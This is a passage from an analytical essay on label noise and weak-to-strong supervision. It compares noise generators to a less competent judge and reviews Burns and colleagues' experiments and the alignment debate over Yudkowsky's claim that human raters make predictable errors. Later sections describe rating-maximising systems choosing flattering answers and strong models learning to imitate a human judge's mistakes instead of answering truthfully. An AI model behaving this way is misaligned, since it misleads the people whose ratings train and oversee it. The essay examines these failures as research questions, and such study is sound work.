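The last term measures the distance left between the student's probabilities $f_s$ and the supervisor's $f_w$ after the student has fitted them as closely as it can. If the supervisor's loss is 0.60 and the remaining distance is 0.15, the student's loss is at most 0.45. Disagreement is useful only because it reflects what the student could not copy, so a student that disagreed at random would gain nothing.

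The result requires the student's class of predictors to contain the correct answer and to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two allowed predictors is also allowed. Single logistic layers do not form a convex class, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju combine 100 of them. Training has to minimise the distance in the direction shown, which is the reverse of ordinary training. The supervisor has to provide probabilities, because a definite label of 0 or 1 makes the distance infinite for any student that is less than certain. A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy, because a student can become less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

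## How closely hard-image noise resembles a less competent judge

Hard-image noise can stand in for a less competent judge to the extent that the two have these properties in common:

- More errors fall on harder cases.
- The same error recurs on similar cases.
- The errors are predictable from the case itself.
- On some kinds of case, wrong answers outnumber right ones.

Burns and colleagues class their weak models' errors as instance-dependent and also describe them as a bias that comes from a lack of capability. Symmetric noise below its limit is neither instance-dependent nor biased in this way. Most methods for learning from biased data require someone to identify the bias beforehand, for instance by naming a group of people for whom a model works badly. That is difficult here because it takes a better judge to say which cases the weak model gets wrong.

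The generators differ in how many of the four properties they reproduce:

| Source of wrong labels | More errors on hard images | Same error on similar images | Predictable from the image | Wrong labels outnumber right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips | no | no | no | no, below the limit |
| Class-conditional flips | no | no | no | only for whole classes, at high noise |
| Random projections | no | only the choice of wrong class | only the choice of wrong class | only above about 50% noise |
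| Averaged training predictions | yes | mostly | yes | yes, on the hardest images |
| A single rater model | yes | yes | yes | yes, on some kinds of image |
| A random rater for each image | yes | in part | in part | where most raters share the error |
| Labels of damaged images, attached to the originals | in part | in part | in part | perhaps, under severe damage |

A single rater model has all four properties, as expected of a judge of limited ability. It is harder to establish whether its errors also resemble those of a person judging a more capable AI system.

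### Hard for the judge, easy for the student

Burns and colleagues regard labels that are good on easy examples and poor on hard ones as a natural form of systematic error. They tried several measures of difficulty, which did not always agree.

For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues measured difficulty by ratings from a chess website. The site treats each attempt as a game between player and puzzle, so a puzzle that defeats strong players gets a high rating. Burns and colleagues caution that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. For text tasks, they trained models of increasing size on correct labels and defined an example's difficulty as the smallest size at which that model and all larger ones answered it correctly. If the smallest of four models is right, the next one wrong and the two largest right, the difficulty is the size of the third.

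They also had GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, judge which of two questions was easier, and combined many such comparisons into a difficulty rating. On mathematics problems, this rating agreed fairly well with human difficulty levels and with the confidence of weak models, but on some language tasks the measures agreed little.

An image can be hard for one model and easy for another, and vision benchmarks often measure difficulty for the wrong model. The generator of Chen and colleagues finds hard images using the same network design as the student that later learns from them, so the label errors it generates fall where the student is weakest. A weak supervisor also errs on many images that the student finds easy. In the ImageNet experiment, the accuracies imply that at least 42 percent of AlexNet's errors fell on images that the larger DINO student could classify correctly after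 training on correct labels.

This difference probably means that the student copies fewer of AlexNet's errors but loses more accuracy from each one it copies. A picture that is easy for the student should lie close to other pictures of its class in the student's features. If AlexNet labelled most of those correctly, the student is likely to classify the picture correctly despite its wrong label, by Lang and colleagues' argument about neighbouring examples. Benchmarks that measure difficulty with a network like the learner would then exaggerate how much a strong student copies. Each copied error does more damage, however, because a wrong label on similar training pictures can turn a right answer on an easy picture into a wrong one, but doesn't lower accuracy on a picture the student would have misclassified anyway.

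A judge who fails on hard cases also leaves the student without correct labels for them. Burns and colleagues separated this effect from that of wrong labels by training models only on easy, correctly labelled examples. In chess, they used puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before this training or slightly worse.

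On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues trained models on a constant number of correctly labelled examples and gradually included harder ones. Accuracy generally rose, but large models often did well after training on easy examples alone. A benchmark could add a control group trained without the mislabelled images to measure how much of the damage from hard-image noise comes from lacking correct labels for those images.

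### One judge or many

A single person, like a trained model, may repeatedly misjudge the same kind of picture. Gu and colleagues draw a random rater for each image to imitate a pool of human raters who are assigned items at random. This makes the errors less consistent.

The random draw preserves the errors that most raters share and turns individual quirks into something closer to random noise.

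Drawing a different judge each time is realistic for ordinary human feedback, because many people usually supply it. The concern in AI alignment is cases that exceed the ability of every available judge, where changing judges may make little difference. Gu and colleagues point out that collecting several labels per item assumes that agreement among raters is more accurate than a single answer. That assumption holds when raters make unrelated mistakes, but if they all lack the same piece of knowledge, adding raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

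We cannot tell from agreement rates how much of their error people share. The three workers whom Wei and colleagues assigned to each CIFAR-10 image gave the same label for 60 percent of the images. Uniform error would produce about that figure if each worker erred independently on 16 percent of all images. So would error strongly concentrated on hard images, if workers never erred on half of the images, erred independently on 42 percent of the other half, and never all chose the same wrong label.

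CIFAR-10H allows a tighter estimate. About 4.8 percent of its human labels are wrong. Pictures that most people mislabel have more than half their labels wrong, so they can make up at most 9.6 percent of the set. The true share is probably much smaller, because many errors must be isolated slips.

But people also supplied the clean labels of CIFAR-10, so if everyone mistakes one animal for another, the clean label contains the same mistake and the dataset counts it as correct. Photographs of everyday objects suit experiments on label noise because people are good at naming them, but for the same reason they provide almost no examples of a mistake that all human judges make. Weak models avoid this problem because people can check the errors the models share, though these are the errors of networks rather than people. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people supervising superhuman models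 may make different kinds of errors from today's weak models, and they suggest testing this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model.

### Errors that the picture gives away

An error can recur without being predictable from the input. A doctor who reads scans alongside the patient's file may repeat a mistake that depends on the file. A student who sees only the scans cannot learn when to expect that mistake, so it looks like noise to them. Conversely, a labeller who tosses a coin to label each blurred image of a cat has a predictable error rate on those images, even though the individual labels are unpredictable.

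ImageNet's labelling mistakes provide some evidence that human labelling errors are predictable. In 2021, VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* described an experiment that tested models only on pictures whose original label was wrong. The models that matched the original labels best did worst on the corrected ones. VentureBeat infers that the models had learned systematic patterns of label error.

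This reversal is partly arithmetic, because a prediction can match the wrong label or the corrected one but not both. Still, a model that had learned nothing about the errors would seldom pick the exact wrong label out of a thousand, unless that label named something visible in the image. This exception matters because about 20 percent of ImageNet photographs contain more than one object, according to an earlier MIT study that VentureBeat also reports. If a picture shows a dog on a sofa, the label "sofa" is predictable but not much of a misjudgement.

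Judges can also have biases that have little to do with difficulty. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder when comparing them, although Burns and colleagues found that some of these may have been easier for small models because they gave more context. If GPT-4 was wrong about those questions, its errors followed length, a surface feature that any student could detect. A human rater who favours long or confident answers would produce similar errors, and students in the equal-accuracy experiments learned length-based errors quickly.

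Hard-image noise doesn't include such biases. Its errors depend on what makes an image difficult, and difficulty often has many causes, such as blur, odd angles and unusual breeds. A student may need a lot of data to learn when each of these makes the judge fail, whereas it has only one rule to learn for a preference for length. A method that copes with hard-image noise could therefore still fail with a judge whose errors are simpler to learn.

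### Wrong more often than right

We cannot tell from a judge's overall accuracy whether it is wrong more often than right on the kinds of case that a student can recognise. A judge with 80 percent accuracy could be right about most blurred images of cats or wrong about nearly all of them.

Wrong labels can more easily become the majority in human feedback than in most vision benchmarks. People who rate AI systems often choose between two answers, so every mistake favours the same wrong one. Under 40 percent symmetric noise, the correct answer's lead shrinks to 20 percent of its original size with two options, but only to 56 percent with ten. Robustness on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet therefore partly reflects how many wrong classes the errors are spread across.

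The comparison is also weak where images are ambiguous. Some noise generators select images that a network classifies with low confidence, and confidence may be low because an image has no single correct label. Wrong labels on such images do fairly little harm. A less competent judge, however, can be wrong about a case that has one right answer. For example, someone who cannot read code may approve a program because it looks tidy, although it contains a definite error that a specialist would find. Rater models include such mistakes, but the boundary-based noise of Zhang and colleagues does not.

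### The dispute over human raters

Writers on AI alignment have cited Rolnick and colleagues as evidence in debating a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, he wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argued that the best explanation of people's ratings also predicts those errors, so a system that learns the ratings faithfully learns an unfaithful description of what people want. He added that a system that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

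*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue from 2024, contrasts this view with the results on label noise. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that mistaken ratings teach an AI to model the process that assigns rewards. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this philosophically plausible but cannot reconcile it with the finding that a network can learn to recognize digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If biased labels only lower performance slightly there, she asks, why should biased human ratings be fatal? She concedes that the experiment may not apply, and notes that it requires the correct label to be slightly more common than any wrong one.

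The argument continued in the comments, where johnswentworth took up Doomimir's side. The optimists argued that models generalised well even when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. Mislabelling a class often, though less than half the time, is itself an error with a compact description. If such errors did the harm that Yudkowsky's claim suggests, test errors should have grown noticeably as the mislabelling became more frequent, and they did not. The optimists also cited the weak-to-strong results, in which larger students repeated fewer of the same supervisor's mistakes. They later made explicit that they denied only that this problem is an obvious route to disaster. They did not claim that label errors are harmless.

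The optimists' opponents replied that the correct label had been the most probable one except at the extreme, where one wrong label was equally common. Accuracy there dropped from nearly 90 percent to about 50, as one would expect from a tie. Yudkowsky's claim concerns cases in which the raters' most common answer is wrong, and the same reasoning predicts that the network would then learn the wrong answer. The opponents did not consider the experiment strong evidence either way. The optimists answered that a network learning the majority label does not by itself confirm the claim, since its outputs have no meaning beyond the labels that people attach to them.

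The opponents are right about what the experiment covers, and the CIFAR-10 results of Oyen and colleagues beyond the tipping point support the opponents' prediction. The optimists also use "describable" in a weaker sense than Yudkowsky does. "A fifth of all ones carry the label 7" compactly describes a dataset, but it doesn't identify which images are mislabeled. The errors in the digit experiment occurred at a regular rate, but they could not be predicted for individual images.

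The opponents added that accuracy does not measure everything a network has learned, because it counts only the top choice. If 20 percent of images of the digit 1 are labeled 7, the network's top choice is still "1", but a system that sampled its answers from the learned probabilities would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

One objection to this account is that accuracy on ImageNet fell as uniform noise increased, even though the correct label was always the most common. With five random labels for each correct one and a thousand classes, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any single wrong one, so the decline must come from limits of training and data, such as the memorisation that hurt plain training on CIFAR-100.

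Both sides also read the weak-to-strong results in their own favour. From the published curves for text tasks, the pessimists estimated that the supervisor was right in about 60 percent of cases, and that the student agreed with it in 90 percent of those cases and 70 percent of the rest. The student would then be wrong in 34 percent of all cases, including 28 percent where it shared the supervisor's mistake. The pessimists attributed all of these shared mistakes to copying.

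As others in the discussion objected, this ignores the mistakes the student would have made even with correct labels. For example, if the student would still have missed half the cases the supervisor got wrong, only 8 of the 28 points would be due to copying.

Yudkowsky's claim about maximising ratings raises an issue that test accuracy does not address. Suppose raters approve 60 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad but flattering ones. A system that picks the answer with the highest predicted approval still picks a good one. It picks a flattering answer only if that answer's approval rate exceeds that of the good ones, which requires raters to approve more than half of the bad answers or fewer than half of the good ones. So the majority judgement must again be wrong, though possibly only on a rare kind of case. A test set gives such cases little weight, but a system that searches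 for highly rated answers may concentrate on them. Burns and colleagues leave open how their student models behave under such optimisation pressure.

### A student that can predict its judge

How much a student copies its judge also depends on how well it can predict the judge before training starts. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human data as current models do. When such a model is trained on human labels, it may learn to output what a person would say instead of its own best answer. Burns and colleagues connect this failure to the "human simulator" described in earlier theoretical work.

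The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no comparable knowledge of their supervisors. GPT-4 had not been trained to predict a much smaller model's mistakes, and larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their set-up may make generalisation look better than it will be. They conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at the task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalise worse after ordinary training. Their test with the weak model's answer written into each example is an extreme case, because the student can copy the answer without learning anything about the weak model.

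The image experiments have the same gap. DINO networks are pretrained without class labels, so nothing in their pretraining reflects how AlexNet classifies images. To reproduce AlexNet's labels for blurred cats, a probe on DINO features has to find a combination of features that happens to pick out the cats AlexNet gets wrong.

A network that learned from captions may already have learned people's mistakes. If many people on the web call alpacas llamas, the network has seen thousands of alpacas with the wrong name. Training labels that contain the same confusion will then be easy to fit, perhaps easier than the correct ones. No generator of hard-image noise reproduces this, because the generators change only the labels and not what the student has already learned.

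Researchers could test whether familiarity with the judge matters by pretraining one student on pictures with captions based on AlexNet's predictions, and another on the same pictures with captions from a different network of equal accuracy. Both would then train on AlexNet's labels for new images. If familiarity matters, the first student should repeat more of AlexNet's errors. The two sets of captions would have to contain equally many mistakes, since otherwise one student might have learned more about the pictures.

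The trend towards less copying in larger students may not continue once the student can predict its judge's labels well. Greater size helps a model learn the task, but it can also help it learn the judge's errors, and test accuracy depends on which improves faster. Stopping training early could keep accuracy from falling, but accuracy would plateau because the student would stop before it had learned everything useful from the labels.

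Of the tasks Burns and colleagues tested, predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer came closest to human judgement, and students did worst on it. They usually recovered about 10 percent of the performance gap and rarely more than 20 percent, even when supervisor and student were fairly similar in size. Copying human errors cannot explain this, because the supervisors were small models and the human preferences served as the correct answers. Burns and colleagues do not explain why students did so much worse on this task than on the other text tasks.
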